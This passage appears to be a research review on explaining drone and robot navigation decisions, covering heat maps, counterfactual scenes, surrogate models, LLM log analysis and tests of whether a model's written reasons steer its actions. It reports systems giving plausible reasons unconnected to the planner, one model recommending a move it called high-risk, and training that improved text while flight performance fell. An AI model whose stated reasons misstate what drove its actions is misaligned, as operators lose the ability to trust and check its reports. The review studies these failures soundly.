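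M = Σ φₖAₖ

with a separate heat map for each of the three outputs.

At step 53 of one simulated flight, the network ordered the drone to fly slowly, climb and turn right. According to the researchers, a map of the stone's two edges contributed most to the low speed. A map of the stone and some ground contributed to the climb, and a map of the stone's right edge and the open space beyond it contributed to the turn. The researchers named these patterns by looking at the maps, so labels such as "right edge" are their interpretation.

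The highlighted ground may be misleading. The value φₖ depends on how the current image differs from the reference image, but the heat map uses the current map Aₖ without subtracting the reference version. A patch of ground could therefore be highlighted even if it looked the same in both images.

To put a command into words, the software compares it with a reference action. To get this reference, He and colleagues gave the network an image without obstacles and a goal 70 metres straight ahead, with the drone stationary. The network's output was 3.71 metres per second forward, almost no vertical speed and a right turn of 4.15 degrees per second. The software sets two thresholds around each reference value. A command between them becomes "maintain", and one outside them becomes a phrase such as "slow down" or "turn right".

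These phrases can be wrong because they don't compare the command with the drone's current motion. If a stationary drone receives a command to fly at 2 metres per second, it will speed up, but the software could describe the command as "slow down" because 2 is well below the reference speed of 3.71. "Fly more slowly than over open ground" would be accurate. Similarly, the reference turn is 4.15 degrees per second to the right, so the software could describe a command to fly straight as a left turn.

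He and colleagues acknowledge that some of their explanations don't make sense, and they plan to improve the network. But the explanation method could also be at fault, and they ran no test to distinguish the two possibilities. They also point out that attribution doesn't show how the network combines its inputs.

### Weights on groups of sensors

Developers can also build a form of explanation into the network. *Interpretable group gated priority traces for scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) does this for a drone in a simulated part of Manhattan with changing winds. The network receives 16 numbers in seven groups, including wind, goal information and distance to the nearest obstacle. At each step, it calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for each group and multiplies the group's processed data by it. The software logs the weights, so an operator could see which groups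 had high weights during a turn.

The drone eventually performed as well as one without the weights, but needed about 12,000 training flights instead of 7,000. The weights are also hard to interpret. Each group's share of the total stayed between about 12 and 17 per cent, close to the 14.3 per cent that equal shares would give. The weights for wind and obstacle distance rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.947. If a gust and an obstacle appeared close together, as in the earlier example record, both weights would probably rise and the operator couldn't tell from them which had caused the turn.

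The network also has a second route that bypasses the weights and carries all 16 numbers, so wind could affect the command even if its weight were close to zero.

The researchers compared the weights with the sensor readings over ten flights. The wind weight followed changes in the wind more closely than the wind's absolute level, and the distance weight behaved similarly. This is evidence that the weights respond to events around the drone, but not that the highly weighted groups determined its movements. The researchers caution that the weights neither prove a cause nor replace counterfactual tests.

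### Scenes that would have changed the command

A counterfactual test needs a realistic alternative input. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (Remman and Lekkas, 2025) describes how to generate such inputs for the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The network controlling it receives 180 lidar distances, one for every 2 degrees around the robot, plus the direction and distance of the goal.

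An existing method changed each lidar distance separately, which produced noise because neighbouring laser pulses usually hit the same object. Remman and Lekkas's software instead places imaginary circles and rectangles around the robot and calculates the distances a lidar would measure. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, searches for an arrangement that makes the network choose the requested action. The algorithm can also favour arrangements that change the original readings as little as possible.

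The researchers tested two of the results with cardboard boxes. In the first test, the room was clear, and they asked what would make the robot reverse. The software suggested an obstacle directly in front of it. When they put a box there, the robot began by reversing.

In the other test, a large box already stood in front of the robot, and the researchers asked what would make it drive forward. The software suggested adding more obstacles in front, which makes little sense to a person. When they added a smaller box, the robot drove forward at first, but then moved back and forth, turned right and went round both boxes. The altered scene had correctly predicted the first command but not the route. The searches took 206 and 40 seconds, too long for an explanation in flight.

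Remman and Lekkas also investigated why the robot tended to turn left. They simulated a box 2.5 metres ahead and generated 100 scenes in which the network turned right instead, all of which had an added obstacle on the left. The network would therefore turn right if the left were blocked, but this doesn't explain its preference for the left, which came from its training.

In these three cases, the software could only add obstacles, so it couldn't show whether a drone would have turned without a tree. Another mode lets imaginary readings replace real ones, even when the real ones are nearer, but the space behind the trunk is still unknown, as in a planner re-run. The search would also be harder for a drone with a depth camera, because a 640-by-480-pixel image has 307,200 distances instead of 180.

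Tests on physical robots are still unusual. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning as limited to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. The experiment with cardboard boxes is an exception, though a room with one or two boxes is much simpler than a street full of cables and branches.

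### Fitting a simpler model

A surrogate is a simpler model that engineers fit to a network's inputs and outputs. One type, the linear model tree, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether the obstacle is closer than 5 metres. Each series ends in a leaf, which contains a simple formula for the command. An investigator can follow the tests to a leaf and read from its formula how much each input counts there.

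*Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) fits such trees to two networks, one that balances a pendulum and one that docks a ship. To explain an action, the software searches the tree for a similar situation with a different action. It then gives that situation to the original network and reports the network's action. An inaccurate tree may lead to a poor example, but the reported action still comes from the network. The software took 0.21 seconds on average for the pendulum and 0.036 seconds for the ship, which would be fast enough for many uses in flight.

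Some of the situations the search found were physically impossible. The free end of a pendulum moves in a circle, so changing only its horizontal coordinate usually puts it somewhere it can't be. On a drone with both a depth camera and a range sensor, a similar search might change a tree's distance to 3 metres in the depth image but leave the range reading at 9 metres. Gjærum and colleagues suggest choosing inputs that don't depend on one another, such as the pendulum's angle, or adding the physical relationship to the search as a constraint.

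Trees can also become too large to read. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022) describes a tree with 681 leaves as too large for a person to follow as a whole. A person could still follow a single decision, because reaching any leaf takes at most 15 questions.

An explanation from a surrogate also depends on how closely the surrogate copies the network. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) measures this as the share of inputs for which both choose the same action. For a drone with continuous commands, an investigator would need a tolerance for counting two commands as the same, such as 2 degrees per second.

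A surrogate can agree with the network most of the time and still be useless for explaining detours. Suppose a test has 1,000 moments of flight, 950 of them straight and 50 during detours. A surrogate that always flies straight agrees with the network 95 per cent of the time but never makes a detour. Investigators should therefore measure agreement on the detours separately.

Success at the task also does not show that a surrogate acts like the network. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) fitted a decision tree to a network that balances a pole on a cart. The tree succeeded in all 50 test runs, but it rapidly switched the direction of the force, while the network applied force smoothly. This is only modest evidence, because it comes from a student project and some of the reported angles contradict one another. Even a surrogate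 that gives the same commands as the network may use different inputs. For example, if the goal direction and the image indicated the same turn throughout the test flights, the surrogate could rely on the goal direction while the network relies on the image.

### Removing the highlighted inputs

The most direct test of an attribution is to remove the inputs it ranks highest and see how much the output changes. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) runs this test on a network that classifies images of hand signs. The software removes pixels in ranked order and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. It also restores pixels to a blurred image, starting with the highest-ranked. A random ranking is the control, since removing any large part of an image is likely to affect the result.

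For a drone, the measure would be the change in its command. Suppose a network outputs a left turn of 20 degrees per second. Covering the highlighted tenth of the image reduces the turn to 6 degrees per second, a change of 14, while covering random tenths changes it by 3 on average. Covering the highlighted part therefore changes the command by 11 degrees per second more than covering a random part of the same size.

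Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, used this type of correction for robots that follow written instructions through buildings. They covered the highlighted areas, measured how much less likely the chosen action became, and subtracted the average effect of random masks. On one set of routes, their method scored 32.0 against 17.7 for Grad-CAM, an older method that weights image maps by gradients. On another set, the scores were nearly equal, at 28.5 and 27.8.

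Yao and colleagues also scored each heat map by how well it matched the objects relevant to the instruction, which is closer to a test of plausibility. If a robot stopped because of a shadow, a faithful heat map would highlight the shadow and score lower on this measure. Their overall score combines both measures, so to score high, a map must look sensible and also highlight what affects the action.

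*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) uses removal to create the attribution itself. Its software blurs random parts of the image 100 times and adds up the resulting changes in a robot's action to find the important areas. A drone's action would include both speed in metres per second and turn rate in degrees per second, so developers would have to decide how to weight a change in one against a change in the other.

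The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which tests vision-language-action models by covering objects and parts of the robot, interprets each result in light of the area covered and the type of fill. The fill matters especially in a depth image. *ClearNav* (2026), a quadrotor controller, converts each distance D to 1/(D + ε), where ε is a small constant, and keeps the largest value in each cell of a coarse grid. If an investigator removed a tree by setting its distances to zero, the network's input would show an obstacle at the closest possible range instead of open air. Filling the area with the sensor's maximum range would work better.

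A removal test can also miss an important input. *ActGaze* (2026) warns that other parts of the image, or other cameras, may make up for the missing area. If either edge of a tree is enough to make the drone turn, covering only one has no effect, as with the tree and the lamp post. *ActGaze* also warns that a covered image may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network may not respond to it as it normally would.

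Neither He and colleagues nor the researchers who assigned weights to groups of sensors ran a removal test. He and colleagues showed example flights and averages, which can make an attribution look reasonable but don't test whether the highlighted inputs produced the command.

### References, overlapping inputs and time

A correct calculation can give a misleading answer if the reference is badly chosen. Suppose a network turns a drone right by 0.5 degrees per second for every degree the goal lies to the right of the drone's heading, and the goal is 20 degrees to the right. The goal contributes 10 degrees per second to the right when measured against a reference of 0 degrees, but 5 degrees per second to the left against a reference of 30 degrees, even though the command is the same.

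He and colleagues used a stationary drone at the start of its flight as the reference. By the time their drone reached a stone, its speed and its distance from the goal had also changed, so the explanation attributed part of the detour to these differences. An operator asking about a detour usually wants to know what the same drone would have done at the same speed without the obstacle. Changing only the image and keeping the other inputs the same would answer that question better. *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management* (2025), which explains how drones switch between mobile network connections, uses a sample of situations from its simulator as the reference. This answers a different question, about how the situation differed from a typical one.

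Inputs that carry the same information cause a different problem. Suppose a depth image and a separate range sensor both detect a tree, and either is enough to cause a full turn. If a full turn counts as 1, the output is 0 with neither input and 1 with one or both. The Shapley value of each input is then 0.5. An operator could conclude that the range sensor was responsible for half the turn, although the drone would have turned just as sharply without it.

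Most attributions explain a single moment, but a detour lasts several seconds. *ClearNav* has a recurrent cell, a form of memory that carries information from earlier steps into the current one. After the drone turns and a tree leaves the image, the tree can still affect the command through this memory. A heat map of the current image would then highlight something else, or nothing useful. For this reason, Yao and colleagues include earlier images in their attributions. Hickling and colleagues followed their drone's attributions over ten steps.

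Some controllers also plan ahead. In *TransNav*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a quadrotor's network to predict a sequence of commands, of which the drone executes only the first. They tested it both in simulation and in real flights. A slight left turn might be a small correction or the start of a wide detour, and the command alone doesn't show which. The rest of the predicted sequence could help an investigator tell, but the drone never flies it, so it is available only if the software has saved it.

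## How are flight records turned into sentences people can use?

Even after an investigator finds the cause of a detour, the operator may see only a map version, two waypoints and a table of costs. Turning these into a sentence takes four steps. In the earlier example record, occupied cells appeared ahead of the drone and the planner routed it left.

1. Choose the events that matter. A flight log has thousands of entries, most of them routine. A simple rule could pick out every moment when the safe waypoint is more than a metre from the desired one. In the example, they are 5.7 metres apart. At five waypoint messages a second, a four-second detour would produce 20 such moments, so the software also has to merge them into one event.
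2. Choose the cause to report. The links in the record lead from the new waypoint back to the occupied cells, and a re-run can test whether the drone would have flown straight on without them.
3. Choose the detail. A remote pilot may need only the direction and the reason, while an engineer may also want the time, the map version and the costs of the other routes.
4. Produce the wording, such as "The drone turned left because its map showed an obstacle 9 metres ahead."

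Only the last step concerns language, so if the software wrongly picks the gust as the cause in step 2, the explanation will be wrong however well it is worded.

### Templates

A template is a sentence with gaps that software fills from the record:

`The drone turned {direction} because its map showed {object} {distance} metres ahead.`

The example record contains a direction and a distance but no object class, so the developers would need a default word such as "something". The generated sentence can't mention a tree unless the record has "tree" in one of its fields.

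A template can still mislead. PX4 uses the code 65,535 for an unknown distance, and a template that treated this as a measurement in centimetres would report an obstacle 655 metres ahead. The template's fixed wording can also mislead, since "because" is justified only if someone has established the cause.

Templates are also rigid, because developers have to foresee each situation and write a template for it. For example, "A tree and a lamp post each blocked the route" and "The gap between a tree and a lamp post was too narrow" need separate templates.

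Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Yourself*, used templates in MIRIAM, a chat interface demonstrated with an underwater vehicle. The operator types a question such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" The software compares a decision tree with the vehicle's status and mission history, finds the possible reasons and estimates the probability of each. The answer labels a reason as high confidence if its probability is above 80 per cent, medium from 40 to 80 and low below 40. In a sample conversation, the software first gives two possible reasons for the climb, getting a GPS fix and moving to a safe depth, each with medium confidence. When the operator asks again later, it gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence.

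The decision tree came from an expert who watched videos of missions and explained the vehicle's behaviour aloud. This method works with any control software, including a neural network, because the expert doesn't need to look inside the software. But if the expert misunderstands why the vehicle surfaces, every answer about surfacing will contain the same mistake.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had not yet evaluated the interface with users. Informal feedback suggested that words such as "likely" might reduce confidence in the system, so the researchers thought they could be unsuitable in high-risk situations. However, lower confidence may be appropriate when the record fits two causes.

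A decision tree learned from data can take the expert's place. In *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022) fitted a tree to data from simulated marine vehicles to predict a vehicle's behaviour from information such as its battery level, location and objectives. When the vehicle starts to avoid an obstacle, the path through the tree produces three items (obstacle avoidance, obstacle found, time), which a text-generation model turns into a sentence. The wording is more flexible than a template's, but the model could add something that isn't in the three items.

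The tree is a surrogate, so it could predict the vehicle's behaviour correctly using rules that differ from the vehicle's own. Gavriilidis and colleagues report that their trees captured the vehicle's decisions correctly in early simulations, but they give no error rate for the trees or the sentences.

### Language models that read the log

A large language model can answer questions that developers didn't foresee. The simplest method is to give it the whole log and the operator's question, but a long log may not fit into the model's input, and irrelevant entries can make its answer worse. Another method, retrieval-augmented generation, first searches the log or its documentation for relevant passages and gives the model only those. The search can miss the entry that matters, such as one about occupied cells when the operator asks about "the left turn".

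*LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses retrieval to help developers analyse PX4 and ArduPilot logs. The software searches descriptions of hundreds of logged values, plots the most relevant values against time and gives the plots to a model that can read images, which writes the report.

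The software was tested on seven PX4 logs, each with a different simulated sensor failure. For the accelerometer failure, it selected the accelerometer's fault flag. It also selected the failsafe status and the turn rate, which a search for the word "accelerometer" could have missed.

But plots can hide the order of events. If a plot 1,000 pixels wide covers a five-minute flight, each pixel represents 0.3 seconds. In the example record, the map update, the new waypoint and the new setpoint all fall within 0.1 seconds, so such a plot wouldn't show which came first. The model would need a closer view or the timestamps as text.

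Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested log reading more directly in *Mission (Im)Possible*. They gave a language model 50 logs, half from PX4 and half from ArduPilot. In 25 of the flights, a flaw in the autopilot's logic had caused a problem, and the other 25 were normal. In one version of the test, the model was given a hypothesis about the flaw to check against the log, and in the other it judged the log without one. They also tested Dronlomaly, an older machine-learning program that looks for unusual motion.

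| Method | Flaws found, out of 25 | False alarms, out of 25 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a hypothesis | 19 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Language model without one | 18 | 11 | 0.67 |
| Dronlomaly | 4 | 15 | 0.18 |

The F1 score combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of flaws found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of flaws missed. A perfect score is 1.

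Giving the model a hypothesis hardly changed how many flaws it found, but reduced its false alarms from 11 to 3. For a detour, it may therefore be safer to ask a model "Does the log show that the planner replaced the waypoint because of the cells at x = 66?" than "Why did the drone turn?" However, Liang and colleagues did not test explanations of detours, and even with a hypothesis the model missed 6 of the 25 flaws.

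The choice of logs also affects the result. The flawed flights came from problems the team's own system had already found, which may have made them easier for the model. But some of the normal logs were earlier false alarms from the same system, which may have made those harder.

### A separate explainer for each part of a robot

Giving a language model less input can make its explanations more accurate. Love and colleagues tested this with HEXAR, their explanation system for a home-assistance robot. The robot has a task planner and four skills: navigating, speaking, asking people for help and recommending pizza recipes. Each of the five parts has its own explainer. The speech explainer uses a template, the help-request explainer uses a causal model, and the navigation explainer is a language model that takes filtered navigation logs as input.

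When a user asks a question, a selector chooses one explainer. If a skill has failed or the plan is invalid, the selector chooses the explainer for that part of the system. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question.

The researchers set up 20 situations, including one where obstacles kept the robot from reaching its destination and one where moving obstacles forced it to change its route. They ran each situation with three versions of the task and asked three questions about each run, which produced 180 explanations per method. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the logs, and with a version that ran all five explainers and used a language model to merge the answers.

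| Method | Gave the main cause | Included a false statement | Gave the cause with nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| One model with all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |

The merged version shows how extra information can cause errors. It ran the right explainer every time, yet almost a third of its explanations contained something false. In one case, the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. The merged explanation gave this reason but wrongly added that the robot had planned to go to the living room without first collecting the coffee from the kitchen. A drone's explanation could go wrong in the same way if a model included a low-battery warning unrelated to the turn.

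HEXAR's selector made only one mistake in 180 explanations. The robot's plan had left out a trip to the living room, and the user asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" The selector chose the navigation explainer, which replied that it didn't have enough information. A drone's detour could be harder to assign to one part, because the detector, the planner and the flight controller may all have contributed. HEXAR allows a selector to combine answers from several explainers, but the tested version always chose one.

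HEXAR's advantage also varied between the robot's skills. It was large for explaining the robot's requests for help from people, where HEXAR used a causal model. For navigation, the skill closest to flying a detour, the single model was competitive. Both methods used a language model to explain navigation, so the main difference was that HEXAR's model received less input.

Three of the authors judged the explanations without knowing which method produced them, and they disagreed on only about 1 per cent of the labels. All the language models in the test were copies of phi4, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. The largest current models might make fewer mistakes with the full logs.

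### Rewriting facts from a knowledge base

A language model can also receive facts that other software has worked out, with instructions only to rewrite them. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, using a robot arm that helps a person inspect the metal cases of computer drives. They used an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate. Logical rules use the ontology to add facts to the robot's records. For example, if one run had a lower cost than another, the rules add the fact that it was cheaper.

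Another program collects the facts about two runs into a long, repetitive text. The language model is told to make this text shorter and easier to read while keeping its meaning. The researchers recorded 18 runs, which gave 153 pairs to compare. At the highest level of detail, the average text shrank from 1,789 words to 132, and its score on a standard test of reading ease rose from 48 to 85. In a separate test, the model shortened its own version, cutting the average from 121 words to 61.

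Their test of whether the meaning survived is weaker. They compared the words in the two texts using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b list how often each word appears in each text, leaving out common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the words appear in the same proportions. The average at the highest level of detail was 0.79, which the researchers interpret as strong agreement. But this measure ignores word order, so "The tree was closer than the post" and "The post was closer than the tree" would score 1 even though they contradict each other. A correct rewording with different vocabulary could score much lower. Counting the false and missing facts would be a better test.

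Shortening an explanation can also remove something the reader needs. In one of the researchers' examples, the model first describes one run as typical and the other as atypical. When the user asks for a shorter version, it leaves out the word "atypical". If a drone's software shortened "A tree and a lamp post each blocked the route" to "A tree blocked the route", the sentence would still be true, but the operator wouldn't know about the second obstacle.

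The knowledge base also has to record what caused a change of course. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues' system compares how long runs took and how much they cost, but not what caused the differences. A similar system for drones could report that today's flight was longer than yesterday's without mentioning the obstacle that made it longer.

### Sentences with no connection to the planner

A language model can write a convincing reason for a detour without any information from the planner. *Trust Through Transparency* (Sotomi, Kodi and Arab, 2025) describes an explanation system built for a wheeled robot that moves among people. One neural network writes a caption for the robot's camera image, and another produces a heat map of it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, turns the caption and a summary of the heat map into a sentence.

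The prompt describes the model as a robot avoiding obstacles and requires a sentence that starts with "I see" and ends with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice". The model receives no map, path or steering command, so it could write "I see two people talking, so I will go around them" when the planner had turned to avoid a box outside the camera's view.

According to the researchers' description of the program, detecting a possible conflict with people triggers both an explanation and a change of path, so the two may happen together. But the model still has no information about which way the robot will turn. The researchers also ran the system while a person drove the robot, and in those runs a phrase about rerouting couldn't describe a decision by the planner.

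The explanations took about 20 seconds to appear on average, and the slowest took 51. The robot's autonomous runs with explanations averaged 22.6 seconds, so the robot could easily have passed an obstacle before the sentence about it appeared.

Of the 30 people surveyed, 73 per cent agreed that the explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, and 67 per cent said the explanations increased their trust. These answers show that people found the explanations plausible, but the survey did not test whether the explanations matched the planner's decisions. The researchers also report 82 per cent accuracy on 196 labelled images, but images and labels alone can't show why a planner chose a path.

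### A reason and a command in one reply

In *Multimodal AI for UAV* (2025), by contrast, the model that writes the reason also chooses the movement. A small commercial drone sends its video to a phone, where a neural network estimates depth from the images. When the phone detects an obstacle, it sends the image, a summary of the depth estimates and other flight data to GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that runs on remote servers. The model replies with one or two commands, such as moving 1 metre to the right, with a reason and a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. The operator approves or rejects the commands.

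The same model produces both the reason and the command from the same image, so the two are connected, but nothing in the system checks that they agree. In one of ten trials, the model recommended moving left while describing the left as high risk. The paper suggests using a fixed format that pairs each action with its justification, or adding software to look for contradictions. Although either could help in a case like this, neither would detect a reason that sounds sensible but had no effect on the command. Finding out whether that happens would require experiments.

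The drone reached its target in seven of ten flights with one chair in the way, and in five of ten with three chairs. Some flights failed because the depth network detected the obstacle too late or misjudged its distance. In those flights, the explanation the model generated could match its command and still be based on a wrong distance.

The model's confidence figure did little to help identify bad commands. The researchers compared it with their own estimates of how likely each one-chair flight was to succeed, and found a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The model's confidence was always between 70 and 90 per cent, while the researchers' estimates ranged from 0 to 100. If the trial numbers in the paper's tables refer to the same flights, the model's confidence averaged 83 per cent for both the seven successful flights and the three failures.

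The researchers then showed the drone's images, commands and explanations to 14 students, only some of whom could see the confidence figure. Those who saw it rated the explanations slightly clearer but slightly less informative, and neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that showing the confidence made the explanations significantly clearer and more informative.

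### What supervisors need to know

People want explanations for more than failures. Love and colleagues based their 20 test situations on categories from a 2024 study by Wachowiak and others, *When do people want an explanation from a robot?* The categories include mistakes, uncertainty, unforeseen circumstances, breaches of social norms and normal behaviour. A drone that explains only its emergencies would leave some questions unanswered, such as why it is flying so slowly.

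Love and colleagues also point out that people tend to ask general questions about what a robot did, because they don't know how its software is organised. An operator is more likely to ask "Why did it turn?" than "Why did the planner replace the waypoint?", so the software that generates the explanation has to find the relevant part of the system itself.

A person who supervises several drones has little time to ask questions or read the answers. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied this problem with DroneResponse, a system for emergency searches, in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021). The DroneResponse screen shows a map, video from each drone and explanations that appear automatically. They first showed a prototype to 26 students, 83 per cent of whom couldn't understand or check all the simultaneous events.

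The researchers then put a short message next to each drone on the map, describing the event and the drone's response, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. A larger box with more detail and still images from the video appeared only when the software's confidence in its decision was low.

Seventy-eight online workers and seven people with drone experience tested the new design. Each worker watched one of five videos, which lasted about 90 seconds, while the experienced participants watched all five. After the drones had explained their behaviour, the video froze and the participants described what was happening. When two drones responded to different events at once, 64 per cent of the workers understood both with short explanations, compared with 48 per cent with detailed ones. This favours short explanations, but the groups averaged only about 16 people, so the difference could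 easily be due to chance.

Participants most often complained that things happened too fast. One experienced participant had time to read the details for only one drone and questioned whether detecting the weather warranted an alert. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend leaving out operational details and prioritising explanations of behaviour that could put the mission at risk. For a detour, "Turning left: obstacle ahead" may be enough during the flight, with the waypoints and costs available afterwards.

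The study also tested whether people notice a wrong but plausible explanation. In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and started tracking it. The screen showed a message that the drone had detected a person, and five of the seven experienced participants believed someone was there. In another video, a drone falsely reported mist, and only two of the seven noticed the error.

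The online workers had similar difficulty. On average, they answered 23 per cent of the questions about the mission correctly when the drone had mistaken an object for a person, compared with 62.5 per cent in a video where a drone had correctly detected mist. Yet 81 per cent of those who saw the false detection said they had looked at the drone's video or wanted to. Many commented that objects in it were hard to recognise, so they may have relied on the message instead.

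Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's decisions without question. Their experiment can't establish this, because nobody saw the same mistake without an explanation. But most of the experienced participants did accept a false statement even though they could watch the video.

Adding evidence to the explanation may not solve the problem either. Some workers looked at the still images in the detailed box instead of the live video, and one took them to be pictures of the person the drone had detected. If the software selects only images that support its claim, checking them does little to protect the user from a false claim.

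A false obstacle, like the one over the open field, could be easier to spot if the screen showed the depth image next to the ordinary video. The operator could then see that the two did not match, without judging the explanation from its wording.

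## When a model writes its reasons before acting, do those reasons steer the flight?

Some drones use the same model to write the reason and choose the movement. The operator might read "A tree blocks the route, so I will turn left" and then see the drone turn left. The written reason may have helped produce the turn, or the camera images may have been enough that the model would have turned left without it. The operator can't tell from the words and the flight alone, because they would look the same in both cases.

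The way engineers connect the text to the motion limits what the text can influence.

### How the text is connected to the motion

*FreeFly-Thinking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model that flies a simulated drone according to a written instruction. The model receives the current camera image, three earlier ones and the drone's recent actions. It has two output parts, called heads. The language head writes a short chain of thought and names an action, such as a left turn. The waypoint head outputs positions and headings for the next three time steps.

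The software places three special markers after the text, and the waypoint head uses the numbers the network computes at those markers. The network processes its input in order, so these numbers can depend on everything before them, including the written reasons. They can also depend directly on the images and the instruction, so the waypoints could come almost entirely from the images, with the text making little difference.

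The training data also leave open whether the reasons steer the flight. A larger model, Qwen-VL-Plus, wrote the example reasons to fit actions the researchers already had. During the first stage of training, the drone's model learned to write similar reasons and to copy the expert's waypoints, but nothing required the waypoints to follow from the reasons.

Training with reasons may have helped slightly. On a test set of 192 flights, the waypoint head ended within 20 metres of the destination 13.1 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for a version trained without reasons. The difference is about four flights, which could easily be chance. Even a real improvement wouldn't show that the text steers the drone, because learning to write about landmarks could improve how the network processes images even if the waypoints don't depend on the words.

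In a second stage of training, Zhou and colleagues rewarded the model for sound reasons and correct actions, but updated only the parameters that generate language. The success rate of the language head's actions rose from 27.6 to 30.4 per cent, while the waypoint head's success rate fell from 13.1 to 9.6 per cent. An operator who read only the text would have seen the improvement and missed the decline in the waypoints.

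In *AERMANI-VLM*, Mishra, Yadav and colleagues (2025) use general-purpose vision-language models to control a drone fitted with a gripper. At each step, the model describes the image, summarises what it has done so far, predicts the result of each available skill and gives its reasoning. It then names one skill from a fixed list, such as turning, moving left or grasping an object, and a conventional program carries it out.

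In this design, the text can influence which skill the drone performs, but not how it carries that skill out. If the model writes "move slightly left to clear the lamp" and selects the skill for moving left, the drone still moves the preset distance. The software also adds the reasoning to the next prompt, so a mistaken sentence can affect later choices.

In 40 simulated trials of each version, the drone completed 87.5 per cent of its tasks when the model wrote out its reasoning before naming a skill, and 15 per cent when the model named a skill without writing anything first. Adding the written parts back one at a time raised the completion rate to 27.5 per cent with the image description, 47.5 with the summary, 57.5 with the predictions and 87.5 with the final reasoning. This is good evidence that writing helps the drone complete its tasks, which mostly involved finding and moving objects.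 But Mishra and colleagues only removed text and never replaced it with text that favoured a different skill, so some of the benefit could come from the extra computation the model performs while writing, whatever the words are.

A language model can also be paired with a conventional controller that flies the drone. In a simulated PX4 quadrotor built for a 2026 master's thesis, the language model receives the drone's state, the positions of tracked objects and the mission. It selects a manoeuvre from a small library and lists any obstacles. A model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of flight and then updates the plan, carries out the manoeuvre and steers around the listed obstacles. The language model's output can therefore influence which manoeuvre the drone performs and what it avoids, but the controller determines the shape of the detour.

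In one test in the thesis, that controller was switched off, so the drone flew directly to its setpoints. The language model declared the obstacle correctly, but the drone hit it. A rationale such as "There is an obstacle ahead and I am flying round it" would have been right about the obstacle but wrong about the flight. To check a rationale from this system, an investigator would need to know both what the model declared and whether the controller was running.

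### The intervention test

Researchers can test whether the text steers the motion with a type of counterfactual re-run. They give the model the same images and replace its reasons. The method resembles covering part of an image to test a feature attribution. For the drone that turned left at the tree, the procedure would be:

1. Save the images, the instruction, the motion history and the random seed, along with the model's own reasons and trajectory.
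2. Feed the model's own reasons back in through the editing software. The trajectory should stay the same. If it changes, the editing process is affecting the result.
3. Replace the reasons with a contradictory version, such as "A tree blocks the left, so I will turn right", and have the model produce a new trajectory.
4. Measure how far the new trajectory is from the original one.

Researchers can also delete the text, replace it with meaningless filler or shuffle its words. These changes help separate the effect of the text's meaning from the effect of having any text at all. Paraphrasing the text is another useful control, because a model may react to unfamiliar wording even when the meaning is the same.

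Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, build the paraphrase into their measure. They define the distance between two trajectories a and b, each with H waypoints, as the average gap between matching waypoints:

D(a, b) = (1/H) Σ |aₖ − bₖ|

The effect of a contradictory text is then

effect = D(contradicted, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

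For example, if the contradictory text moves a drone's next three waypoints by 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 metres, the average shift is 1.5 metres. If a paraphrase moves them by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres, the average shift is 0.3 metres, and the effect of the changed meaning is the difference, 1.2 metres.

This number doesn't show the direction of the change. If a drone's text changed from "left" to "right", the number could be 1.2 metres whether the drone moved right, moved further left or slowed down. Researchers also need to check whether the trajectory changed in the way the new text describes.

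### Opposite results for two driving models

The intervention tests described here used self-driving models. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them in the CARLA driving simulator. ORION answers questions about the scene and condenses the answers into a compact signal for the planner. NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 write a free-form chain of thought. Their trajectory generator has access to the image data and to the network's internal record of the text.

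The researchers first checked how often the text and the motion agreed about speeding up, slowing down or keeping a steady speed. For ORION, agreement ranged from 74 to 100 per cent, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. Agreement was almost perfect for the Alpamayo models in some conditions, but for Alpamayo 1.5 it fell to 13 per cent at medium range from a stopped car. The low scores arose partly because the Alpamayo cars slowed early and the model kept writing about slowing down when the car had almost stopped.

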